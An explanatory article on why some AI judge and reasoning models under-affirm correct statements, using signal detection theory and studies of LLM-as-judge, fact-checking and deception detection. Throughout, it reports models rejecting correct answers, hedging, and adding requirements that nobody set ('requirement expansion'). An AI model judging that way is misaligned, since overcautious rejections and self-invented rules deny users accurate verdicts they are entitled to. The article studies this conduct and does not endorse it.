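# Why some reasoning models avoid saying that a statement is correct

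## Yes-or-no judgments and the ways a model can avoid saying yes

Language models often have to decide whether something is correct. A user pastes in a claim and asks if it is true, or a program sends a question and a proposed answer to be graded. Some recent models answer yes to such requests less often than the facts warrant. They reject correct claims and answers, say that they cannot tell, or discuss the matter without reaching a decision. Other models say yes too often.

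A typical item in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) is the question of when Toyota first came to the United States. The reference answer is 1957. One model had proposed 1958, and other models, called judge models, then received the question and the proposed answer, with instructions to judge whether that answer was correct. A judge model's final label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", is its verdict, and a verdict of "correct" is an affirmative verdict. The right verdict in this case was "incorrect".

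Grading of this kind is common because developers who test a model on thousands of open questions cannot pay people to read every reply. Hallucination detection is nearly the same task, except that the judge looks for invented facts in another model's text. The most public use is fact-checking. On the social network X, users tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 17.8% of 169,137 prompts sampled from Grok in the spring of 2025 were verification requests.

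Many of the models that now do this work are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Other models also produce a chain of thought if prompted to. On the Toyota item, a model might recall that exports began in the late 1950s, go back and forth between 1957 and 1958, and then settle on an answer. Only the final answer counts as the verdict. Long reasoning can catch an error that a quick answer would miss, but it can also raise doubt about an answer that was right.

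### Three ways of not saying yes

Suppose the proposed answer had been 1957, so that the right verdict is yes. A model can withhold that yes in quite different ways.

The model can give a firm but wrong "no": "Incorrect. Toyota entered the American market in 1958." It can abstain by saying outright that it does not know or cannot decide: "I can't establish the year with confidence." Or it can give a non-committal answer that discusses the question without a usable verdict: "Toyota set up its American sales company in 1957 and sold its first cars there in 1958, so much depends on what 'came to' means."

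A wrong "no", an abstention and a non-committal answer all lower the yes-rate, the share of all items that a model judges correct, so they look the same in a table that counts only yeses. But a wrong "no" misinforms the person who asked, while an abstention is the proper reply if the model lacks the fact, and a non-committal answer may contain everything they need except the decision. Hedging makes these responses even harder to distinguish, since wording such as "partly correct" or "cannot be confirmed" can either weaken a verdict or replace it.

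Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected Grok's public replies about 24,439 posts that users had questioned. Grok judged 40.0% of the posts true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%. Mixed verdicts were therefore about ten times as common as open abstention. Some of those posts surely deserved a mixed verdict. But when Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample of them, it found 100 of the 167 claims it could resolve to be accurate, which suggests that Grok often gave a mixed verdict in place of a yes. This is only weak evidence, because Perplexity is also a chatbot and can be wrong.

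In the same work, a language model sorted Grok's replies into the four classes, and two people checked 100 of them. Where both people had chosen true or false, they agreed 99% of the time. Their agreement fell to 84% over all four classes, and nearly all the disputes, including those with the sorting model, were about whether a reply belonged in the middle category, mixed. Any figure for non-committal answers therefore depends somewhat on who sorted the replies.

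Abstention can also make a model look better than it is, because a test that penalises only contradictions rewards a model for taking no position. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave four small models 204 logic problems and asked two questions about each: does the conclusion follow from the premises, and does its negation follow? They labelled a problem "true" if the model's probability of "yes" for the conclusion was at least 0.60 and exceeded that for the negation by at least 0.10. They labelled the reverse "false" and everything else "uncertain". Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever supported both a conclusion and its negation, and would have come first on a test of consistency alone, but it committed to "true" or "false" on only 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79.4% and was inconsistent on every one. These small models had no reasoning training, the task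 was deduction, and "uncertain" was a label computed from probabilities, not a sentence the model wrote, but the same scoring problem applies to reasoning models.

### Four outcomes and a formula

Leave the missing verdicts aside for a moment. A yes-or-no test then has four possible outcomes.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Item is correct | correct acceptance | false rejection |
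| Item is incorrect | false acceptance | correct rejection |

Once missing verdicts come back in, a false rejection is any correct item that the model fails to call correct, whatever it wrote instead. (How a benchmark scores answers without a verdict is a choice, and one that can move the result.)

Accuracy depends on these outcomes and on one more number, the base rate, which is the share of items in the test set that really are correct:

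accuracy = base rate × share of correct items accepted + (1 − base rate) × share of incorrect items rejected

If a judge accepts 60% of correct items and rejects 96% of incorrect ones, its accuracy on a set that is half correct and half incorrect is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.78.

Real sets seldom contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the experiments of Tu and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 23.2% of the factual questions in Natural Questions and 94.0% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. If the imaginary judge kept the same two rates on both sets, it would score 88% on the first and 62% on the second. A judge that says yes too rarely can therefore score well when most of the answers are wrong, and the fault noticeably lowers its score only when most of them are right.

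### Separating ability from bias

Accuracy reflects both how well the model can tell correct items from incorrect ones and how ready it is to say yes. Psychologists typically measure these separately using signal detection theory, which began with studies of how people detect faint sounds and lights.

The theory assumes that the judge has some amount of evidence in favour of each item. Correct items have more on average, but the amounts vary, so correct and incorrect items form overlapping bell curves. The judge says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Raising the criterion reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Reducing both at once requires better evidence.

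Let H be the share of correct items that the judge accepts and F the share of incorrect items that it accepts. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that matter here:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge can tell the groups apart, and 0 means the judge cannot do so at all. The second, c, measures response bias. It is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means the judge leans towards "no".

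For the imaginary judge, H = 0.60 and F = 0.04. Then z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.75, which gives

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0

c = −½ × (0.25 − 1.75) = 0.75

In the picture, the curves are 2 standard deviations apart, so a neutral criterion would be 1 standard deviation above the centre of the curve for incorrect items. This judge's criterion is 1.75 standard deviations above that centre.

If the judge's ability stays the same and the criterion moves back to the midpoint, H becomes 0.84 and F becomes 0.16. Accuracy on a balanced set rises only from 78% to about 84%, but the share of correct items that the judge fails to accept drops from 40% to 16%, and the yes-rate rises from 32% to 50%.

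An accuracy of 78% could also come from a judge with no bias and less ability, one that accepts 78% of correct items and 22% of incorrect ones (d′ = 1.5, c = 0). Lowering the threshold for saying yes would help the first judge, but the unbiased one needs to get better at telling correct items from incorrect ones. Stanislaw and Todorov mention an older case of the same confusion, in which radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. The disagreement turned out to be partly due to differences in their response biases.

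On a balanced set the sign of c needs no calculation at all. It is positive exactly when false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

The same measure can also show a bias toward saying yes. Tu and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B judge its own answers to Natural Questions. It wrongly accepted 38.2% of all items and wrongly rejected 3.6%. Since 76.8% of the answers were incorrect and 23.2% correct, F ≈ 0.50 and H ≈ 0.84. This gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.5, which means the model says yes far too easily.

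The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence is normally distributed and has the same spread for correct and incorrect items. If it does not, d′ changes whenever the criterion changes. Researchers can test this with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts alone. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions, used the probability of each answer as the evidence, and found unequal spread in all 42 conditions. The experiment examined models' own answers rather than their verdicts on somebody else's, but it is reason enough to treat d′ and c as approximations and to ignore small differences between models.

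A very cautious judge may also accept no incorrect items, in which case c can't be calculated directly because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items in each group, but c then depends on the size of the test. If H is 0.60 and there are no false acceptances, c is about 1.0 with 50 items of each kind and about 1.4 with 500.

The value of c also doesn't show which of the three behaviours described above occurred. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, counting a refusal as a "yes" and every other reply as a "no". If a study of factual verdicts likewise counts every reply other than "yes" as a "no", then a wrong "no", an abstention and an evasive essay all raise c by the same amount.

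### When a low yes-rate is justified

Conservative bias here means a tendency to say yes less often than the model's ability to tell correct statements from incorrect ones would justify. A low rate of yes answers is not enough to show this bias.

The simplest alternative explanation is that most of the items are wrong. Professional fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful, and Wack and Warren cite figures that put the share of "true" or "mostly true" verdicts at 11% for PolitiFact and 29% for Snopes. A model could therefore say yes to only one in nine PolitiFact claims and still judge every claim correctly.

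Even a positive c can be appropriate. When correct items are rare, a judge makes fewer mistakes overall if it asks for stronger evidence before it says yes. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, an experiment with monkeys, uses a standard formula for the best criterion, which combines the base rate with the value of each of the four outcomes. If both kinds of error cost the same, it reduces to

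best c = ln[(1 − base rate) / base rate] / d′

On Natural Questions, where the base rate of correct answers was 23.2%, the best c for a judge with d′ = 2.0 is about 0.6. The imaginary judge's c of 0.75 is close to that, and its accuracy is 88%, compared with 84% for the same judge without bias. On GSM8K, where 94.0% of the answers were correct, the best c would be about −1.4, so 0.75 is far too high. Human observers also lower c as the base rate rises, but only slightly. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, average c was 0.15 when the base rate was 25% and −0.13 when it was 75%.

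Caution can also be reasonable when accepting a false statement does more harm than rejecting a true one, for instance when a judge model screens medical advice.

All this assumes that the judge has some idea of the base rate, but a prompt usually doesn't give one. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the effect of stating a base rate in a related task. The study asked open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Stating 80% instead of 20% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to almost every text, whichever percentage the prompt stated. Averaged over all 72, the criterion c moved by 1.19 and sensitivity d′ by only 0.14.

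However, after their training as assistants, five of the six models shifted their preference by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as an ideal observer would have. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average, as much as the whole bias of the imaginary judge. These numbers do not transfer to reasoning models judging factual truth, because Laubrock's models judged authorship and answered without reasoning first. Still, they are a reason not to treat the criterion as a fixed trait of a model, since how readily a model says yes may depend on the prompt.

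## Score tables in which models reject correct answers

In an experiment by Tu and colleagues, a reasoning model rejected more than half of the correct answers it was shown to school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B answered 500 problems from GSM8K and got 94.0% of them right. The reasoning model, GLM4-Z1-32B, accepted only 42.8% of the 500 answers. GLM4-32B, the ordinary chat model from which the Chinese company Zhipu AI developed it, accepted 91.6%. The ordinary model's verdicts were accurate 87.6% of the time, and the reasoning model's 44.0%.

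On Natural Questions (NQ), where most of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong, the ranking reversed, and the reasoning model judged more accurately (79.4% against 52.0%). The two models had the same instructions both times. The reversal comes partly from the mix of right and wrong answers and partly from a change in how the models judged, and the published figures are detailed enough to separate the two effects.

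### "Certain" or "uncertain"

Tu and colleagues compared ten judge models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Llama 3.1, the two GLM models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answers came from the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1. Besides NQ and GSM8K, the questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer.

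The prompt told the judge to reply only "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it was not. There was no separate reply for a wrong answer, so the judge had to reply "uncertain" whether it had found an error, had no idea, or thought the answer was probably right but was not sure. The paper counts all of these replies as rejections, so its false rejections include both denials and doubt, some of which may have been honest.

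The ban on other words also kept the judges from writing out any reasoning, so GLM4-Z1-32B had to answer immediately even though it was trained to reason. Half of the columns in the paper's tables are labeled "w/ Think", which means that the judge saw the *answerer's* reasoning along with the answer, not that the judge reasoned. The figures above, and those below unless noted otherwise, come from the condition in which the judge saw only the question and the answer.

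### The same two judges on three sets of questions

The percentages in the paper convert exactly into counts out of 500. For Qwen3-8B's answers, the two GLM models produced these results:

| Questions | Judge | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected | Yes-rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | GLM4-32B | 112 of 116 | 148 of 384 | 69.6% | 52.0% |
| NQ | GLM4-Z1-32B | 87 of 116 | 310 of 384 | 32.2% | 79.4% |
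| HotpotQA | GLM4-32B | 125 of 133 | 167 of 367 | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA | GLM4-Z1-32B | 46 of 133 | 344 of 367 | 13.8% | 78.0% |
| GSM8K | GLM4-32B | 433 of 470 | 5 of 30 | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| GSM8K | GLM4-Z1-32B | 202 of 470 | 18 of 30 | 42.8% | 44.0% |

Take NQ first. The reasoning model accepted 75.0% of the correct answers and rejected 80.7% of the incorrect ones. The ordinary model accepted nearly all the correct answers (96.6%) but rejected only 38.5% of the incorrect ones. Since only 23.2% of the answers were correct, rejection counted for more:

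GLM4-Z1-32B: 0.232 × 0.750 + 0.768 × 0.807 = 0.794

GLM4-32B: 0.232 × 0.966 + 0.768 × 0.385 = 0.520

Now suppose that both judges kept these habits but that 94.0% of the answers were correct, as on GSM8K:

GLM4-Z1-32B: 0.940 × 0.750 + 0.060 × 0.807 = 0.753

GLM4-32B: 0.940 × 0.966 + 0.060 × 0.385 = 0.931

The base rate alone can reverse the ranking. The two judges would tie at a base rate of about 66%. The reasoning model would score higher below that rate, and the ordinary model would score higher above it. A benchmark's designers could therefore decide which judge wins by choosing whose answers to include in the test.

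But the reasoning model actually scored 44.0% on GSM8K, not 75.3%. The rest of the drop occurred because the model accepted only 43% of the correct answers on GSM8K, compared with 75% on NQ.

The signal detection measures from the previous section show that both judges have the same ability on NQ, with a d′ of about 1.5, but the criterion c is about −1.1 for the ordinary model and 0.1 for the reasoning model. GLM4-Z1-32B was therefore close to neutral on NQ, and looks strict partly because the ordinary model was so lax. On HotpotQA it did lean towards "no", with a c of about 1.0 against −0.8 for the ordinary model. A criterion of 1.0 would be close to the best one for a set in which only 26.6% of the answers are correct, but the judge did not have this figure.

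GSM8K is the odd case. The reasoning model accepted 43% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Its d′ was about 0.1, though this estimate is rough because only 30 answers were incorrect. The ordinary model did little better, with a d′ of about 0.4, and said "certain" to almost everything. With so little ability and so high a base rate, the best policy would have been to say "certain" every time, which would have scored 94.0%, more than either judge achieved. By that standard, GLM4-Z1-32B gave far too few affirmative verdicts. It is less clear that the model was overcautious given the information it had. If a judge cannot check a sum in its head and has no information that nearly all the answers are correct, "uncertain" is the proper reply under the instructions.

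The gap also appeared when other models supplied the GSM8K answers. With answers from Qwen3-14B, again 94.0% correct, the reasoning model had a yes-rate of 45.8% and the ordinary model 92.8%. With answers from Qwen3-32B, the yes-rates were 22.0% and 98.4%. Worse answers cannot explain why the reasoning model's yes-rate fell by about half, because slightly more of the Qwen3-32B answers were correct (95.8%).

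Showing the judge, GLM4-Z1-32B, a worked solution raised its yes-rate on Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers from 42.8% to 86.2%, and its accuracy from 44.0% to 83.8%. It accepted 410 of the 470 correct answers, but also 21 of the 30 incorrect ones. On NQ's factual questions, the same change made the judge more lenient and less accurate, because the answerer's reasoning was often fluent but wrong. Its yes-rate rose from 32.2% to 63.6%, and its accuracy dropped to 52.8%.

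Irrelevant text in the answerer's reasoning also made some judges accept fewer answers. In another experiment on NQ, Tu and colleagues began the reasoning with four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. DeepSeek-V3.1's yes-rate as a judge fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 92.8%. The judges were asked only about the answer, yet the added sentences led DeepSeek-V3.1 to reject nearly every correct one.

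### Other judges, and some cells to distrust

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many correct arithmetic answers. It can reason at length before answering but did not do so in these tests. It rejected 161 of Qwen3-8B's 470 correct GSM8K answers, or about a third. These false rejections made up 32.2% of all items in that test, and the share was between 38.8% and 49.0% with the other three answerers.

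Claude was too strict about school problems but far too lenient about competition problems. On a selection from MATH-500, the same model with the same prompt rejected only 2 of the 70 correct answers and accepted 49 of the 70 incorrect ones.

Models without this kind of reasoning training also reject correct answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which have no such training, wrongly rejected 5.2% and 6.0% of all items when judging Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers, 95.6% of them correct, the figures rose to 32.6% and 46.0%. All six judges in that test, including Claude, wrongly rejected at least 32% of the items. Something about the way DeepSeek-V3.1 presented its answers may have led the judges to reject them, but it can't be identified from the scores.

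The "conservativeness" column gives false rejections as a share of *all* items, although the paper defines it as the proportion of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. This is clear from the figures for GLM4-Z1-32B on GSM8K, where 44.0% accuracy, 2.4% false acceptances and 53.6% false rejections add up to exactly 100%. The difference hardly matters on GSM8K, since nearly all the items are correct, but on NQ the reasoning model's "conservativeness" of 5.8% means that it rejected 29 of only 116 correct answers, or 25%.

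Some of the table entries for Claude are wrong. Its yes-rates on Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA answers (73.0% without the answerer's reasoning and 85.0% with it) and its false acceptances are identical to those in the row for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's reported accuracy of 84.6% and false rejections of 6.0% imply a yes-rate of 30.0% without the reasoning, not 73.0%. On the full MATH-500 set, Claude's two accuracy figures appear to be swapped. These errors do not affect the main result, because the GSM8K figures for Claude and the whole GLM comparison pass the same arithmetic checks.

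### Reasoning models that do reason before judging

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gave ten reasoning models the correct answer and room to reason, both of which the judges in the GLM comparison lacked. Each model saw 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many fields. For each question, it only had to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer matched the verified correct answer. Each model did this with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort, and 36,000 verdicts.

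The judges were right 96.5% of the time. Of their 1,267 errors, 68.0% were false acceptances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call this share leniency, and it varied widely between models with similar accuracy. False acceptances made up 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 214 errors, but only 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's 158. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b also made more false rejections than false acceptances, while the other seven reasoning models made more false acceptances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because they came from another Google model.

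Leniency is a cruder measure than c. It counts only errors, and it depends on how many of the answers were correct, since a judge cannot wrongly reject a wrong answer. The study also took some of its labels from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its label, and people labeled only the remaining 47 items. If nearly all the judges had rejected a correct answer, the study would have labeled that answer incorrect, and the results would not have shown the judges' strictness.

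More reasoning did not make the judges stricter. At the default setting, which is medium effort, 69.2% of errors were false acceptances, compared with 66.9% at low effort. This 2.3-point difference is not statistically significant, and it is in the direction of more leniency with more reasoning. Qwen 3.8 27B was more lenient at default effort than at low effort (77.6% against 50.0%), while DeepSeek V4 Pro was less lenient (38.6% against 50.8%), though each of these percentages is based on only 49 to 70 errors. The comparison is also limited because low effort still involves some reasoning, and a judge given the correct answer has little left to work out.

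The wording of the prompt mattered far more. False acceptances made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long one. False rejections tripled from about 76 to about 226, while false acceptances fell from about 330 to about 249, so overall accuracy barely changed (96.6% and 96.0%). The long prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and to fail the whole response for one critical error. A judge that followed these instructions could reject an answer that matched the reference. On 124 items about which nearly all the combinations agreed, GPT-5.6 Terra made one error with the minimal prompt and 41 with the long one, all false rejections.

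*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a second study of reasoning models as judges. It attributes some false rejections to the models applying requirements that nobody had set. The study collected 2,458 cases, each pairing a long piece of AI work with one requirement. The work included research reports and complete records of coding sessions. Human annotators decided whether the work met each requirement, and 18 models, all but one in a reasoning mode, then gave their own yes-or-no verdicts.

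Peng and colleagues read through the errors and found two main kinds. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts a fragment of evidence as if it met the whole requirement. In what they call requirement expansion, the judge adds conditions of its own, such as a particular wording. For example, one research report described GitHub filters that deal with matches to public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked a requirement about these filters as unmet because the report did not explicitly call them a necessary safeguard, although the annotators had marked it as met.

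Different models were strict about different kinds of work. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, where it often treated optional steps as obligations, but permissive about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about research reports and permissive about coding sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was permissive about both. People based these descriptions on reading errors, not on separate rates of false rejection, and five of the six errors the paper prints as examples are false acceptances. Still, like Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on the two sets of mathematics problems, the descriptions suggest that a model's strictness on one kind of material is a poor predictor of its strictness on another.

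The main score in this benchmark, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of correct items accepted and the share of incorrect items rejected. It removes the reversal seen in the GLM comparison. The annotators judged 39% of the requirements for research reports and 83% of those for coding sessions to be met, but a judge that always said no would score 50 on both. Balanced accuracy does not show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge that accepts 70% of correct items and rejects 90% of incorrect ones scores 80, the same as a judge that accepts 90% of correct items and rejects 70% of incorrect ones.

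In a prompt experiment, Peng and colleagues told six of the models to say yes only if the work met the requirement explicitly and completely. On coding sessions, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Presumably Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi had already been fairly strict.

### Fact-checking, label by label

Fact-checking is closer to the everyday question of whether a statement is true, and its datasets often include a third label, "not enough information". A model that avoids saying a statement is correct could give a true statement that label, or label it "false". Overall accuracy doesn't show how often either happens, so only results broken down by label are useful here.

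In *I Tried to Trick 7 AI Models With Fake Facts*, an informal test by ademolabalogun (2026), seven models made three errors on 40 statements. In all three, a model rejected a true statement, but the false statements were so blatant (for example, that the First World War ended in 1925) that the models could hardly have accepted any.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, provide the most direct evidence that reasoning models lean towards answering "false". They asked two reasoning models and two instruction-following models to label news items and claims as real or fake. The reasoning models caught more of the fakes but also called items fake more often overall, a tendency Wang and colleagues name over-verification. The reasoning models checked more points per item, and a single doubtful point tended to make them label the whole item fake. This explanation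 is a reasonable guess but has not yet been demonstrated, since it rests on a count of the steps and a worked example.

The accuracy figures seem consistent with a tendency to reject correct statements. On GossipCop++, which has equal numbers of real and fake items, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 58.1% and the ordinary model Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.7%. On PolitiFact++, which has 194 real items and 97 fake ones, they scored 57.1% and 82.5%, so the gap grew from under 6 points to 25. Two other sets with mostly real items had gaps of 20 and 14 points. On all three mostly real sets, gpt-oss-120b scored lower than a program that labelled everything real. If it identified every fake item in PolitiFact++, it must have called about 64% of the real items fake.

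The two models come from different companies and differ in much besides reasoning training, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between the GLM models. It also has only two labels, so a model that was unsure still had to choose one. Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on explanations written by gpt-oss-120b, keeping only those that had reached the right label. The small model scored 56.8% on PolitiFact++, almost exactly its teacher's score, but 83.4% when trained on explanations from Qwen3-32B. Keeping only correct verdicts evidently does not remove the teacher's problem. This may be because a teacher that leans towards "fake" gets more of the fake items right, so the remaining examples are also skewed towards "fake".

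There is less evidence about the third label, and much of it concerns the software around the model. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed 293 claims through a system that searches for evidence, gives it to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for a verdict and then checks that verdict against fixed rules. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

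The model declined to commit itself in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, which the rules overturned. One rule, for instance, required at least one passage that the model had marked, with a confidence of 0.6 or more, as agreeing with its verdict. The final labels therefore show more than twice as many abstentions as the model made. Some of the 34 claims were false, so not all of these cases were failures to confirm a true statement. The main runs used a single model, so they cannot show whether reasoning training contributed to the abstentions.

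Some models have the opposite fault and give a definite verdict when the evidence is insufficient. In *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to verify claims by searching and reasoning, the larger versions recognised fewer of the "not enough information" items than the 3-billion-parameter versions in both model families tested. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes an older type of classifier, without any written reasoning, that gave a definite verdict on 978 of 1,025 claims that lacked sufficient evidence. The main cause was again a rule, which compared the scores for "support" and "contradict" and ignored the score for "neutral", however high it was.

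What a score means also depends on how the test items were made. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that some datasets create their "not enough information" items by leaving out all evidence, while others supply relevant but insufficient evidence. Noticing that evidence is absent is easier than recognizing that it is insufficient, and a single score for the label can hide which of the two a model has learned.

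*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists overcaution among the typical errors of a one-billion-parameter model, which was trained for the study to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model would require explicit evidence for every part of a claim and reject the claim even when the evidence supported most of it. This is similar to the requirement expansion that Peng and colleagues saw in much larger models, although it may be correct to reject a claim with one unsupported part.

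No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart on the same claims and reported, label by label, how often each wrongly chose "not enough information". That reasoning models overuse this label is plausible but untested. There is better evidence that they overuse "fake", though it comes from few models.

### Why a correct answer was rejected

Even a perfect table of errors would not show what caused them. GLM4-Z1-32B rejected 268 correct answers to school arithmetic problems. It may have been unable to do the sums without writing them down, so that its rejections accurately reflected its uncertainty. It may have judged most of the answers right, but with too little confidence to count as "sure". Its reasoning training may have raised the amount of evidence it needs for a yes, or may only have left it bad at one-word replies, which that training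 gave it little practice in. Each explanation would produce the same 53.6% in the table, but they call for different remedies. Longer reasoning might help a model that needs to write out the sums, but do nothing for one that judges the answers right and still falls short of "sure". To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to keep the model and the questions fixed and change one thing at a time, and the obvious first change is whether the model reasons before it gives its verdict.

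## Comparisons of answers with and without reasoning

Reasoning lowers the yes-rate of some models and raises it in others, and in at least one model the direction depends on the task. Researchers have tested this either by comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same company or by running the same model with and without reasoning.

A reasoning model and a non-reasoning model differ in training as well as in whether they write out their reasoning, and usually in size and age too. Switching off reasoning in a single model keeps training, size and age fixed, but the model has still been trained to reason. This was true of GLM4-Z1-32B when it rejected many correct arithmetic answers while answering without written reasoning.

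### Genuine and fake hotel reviews

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, had eight models judge whether the writers of 200 hotel reviews were lying or telling the truth. Half of the reviews were genuine and half were fake. Six of the models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from one company. Every model judged all the reviews under three prompts. The neutral prompt asked only whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, another began by warning that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", and the last stated that exactly half of the reviews were deceptive. The share of reviews judged truthful is the yes-rate for this task:

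| Model | Neutral prompt | Warning | Base rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (ordinary) | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (ordinary) | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 (ordinary) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

On average, the reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews truthful and the ordinary models 71.0%. Barkett and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps make a model "slow down" and interrupt a default assumption that people are honest. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called more reviews truthful than its ordinary model, V3, under all three prompts. These two are the best-matched pair, since DeepSeek trained them from the same base model. The averages also leave out o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released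 alongside o3. Under the neutral prompt, o4-mini recognised only 7% of the fake reviews, even fewer than GPT-4.1.

Under the warning prompt, o3 was neutral: half the reviews were genuine, and it judged 49.5% truthful. It correctly classified 74% of the genuine reviews and 75% of the fake ones, so its criterion c was almost exactly 0. It looks sceptical only in comparison with GPT-4.1, which judged nearly all the reviews truthful.

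The yes-rates and accuracies also give a rough estimate of each model's ability to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 accepted 99% of the genuine reviews and 90% of the fake ones, for a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −1.8. o3 accepted 75% and about 40%, for a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about −0.2. If these estimates are right, o3 was no better than GPT-4.1 at telling the two apart, and its higher accuracy (67.0% against 54.5%) came from accepting reviews less readily. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is shaky, though, because it depends on the one genuine review that the model rejected.

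Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly conservative, and only under two of the prompts. After the warning, it accepted about 39% of the genuine reviews and 19% of the fake ones, which gives a criterion (c) of about 0.6. Under the neutral prompt, its c was about −0.5, so a small change of wording moved it by more than 1. It is also the model least certain to have reasoned, because it writes out long reasoning only when the user turns that mode on, and the paper's description of its method does not mention the setting.

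Judging honesty is also a different task from judging facts. Nobody can look up whether a stranger's hotel room was clean, so a model has to judge the review by its style and by a general assumption about how often people lie. A model could take people at their word and still require strong evidence before accepting a date or a sum.

A prompt can easily change that general view, even in newer models. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements, about half of them deceptive, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and students' denials of cheating. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception. The models judged 58.3% of the statements truthful overall. The share was 32.2% when the prompt described the verifiability approach, which holds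 that liars avoid details somebody could check, and 88.1% when it described truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people tend to believe it. Accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% with every theory. Markowitz and Levine write that a theory gave the models a decision rule but no better evidence.

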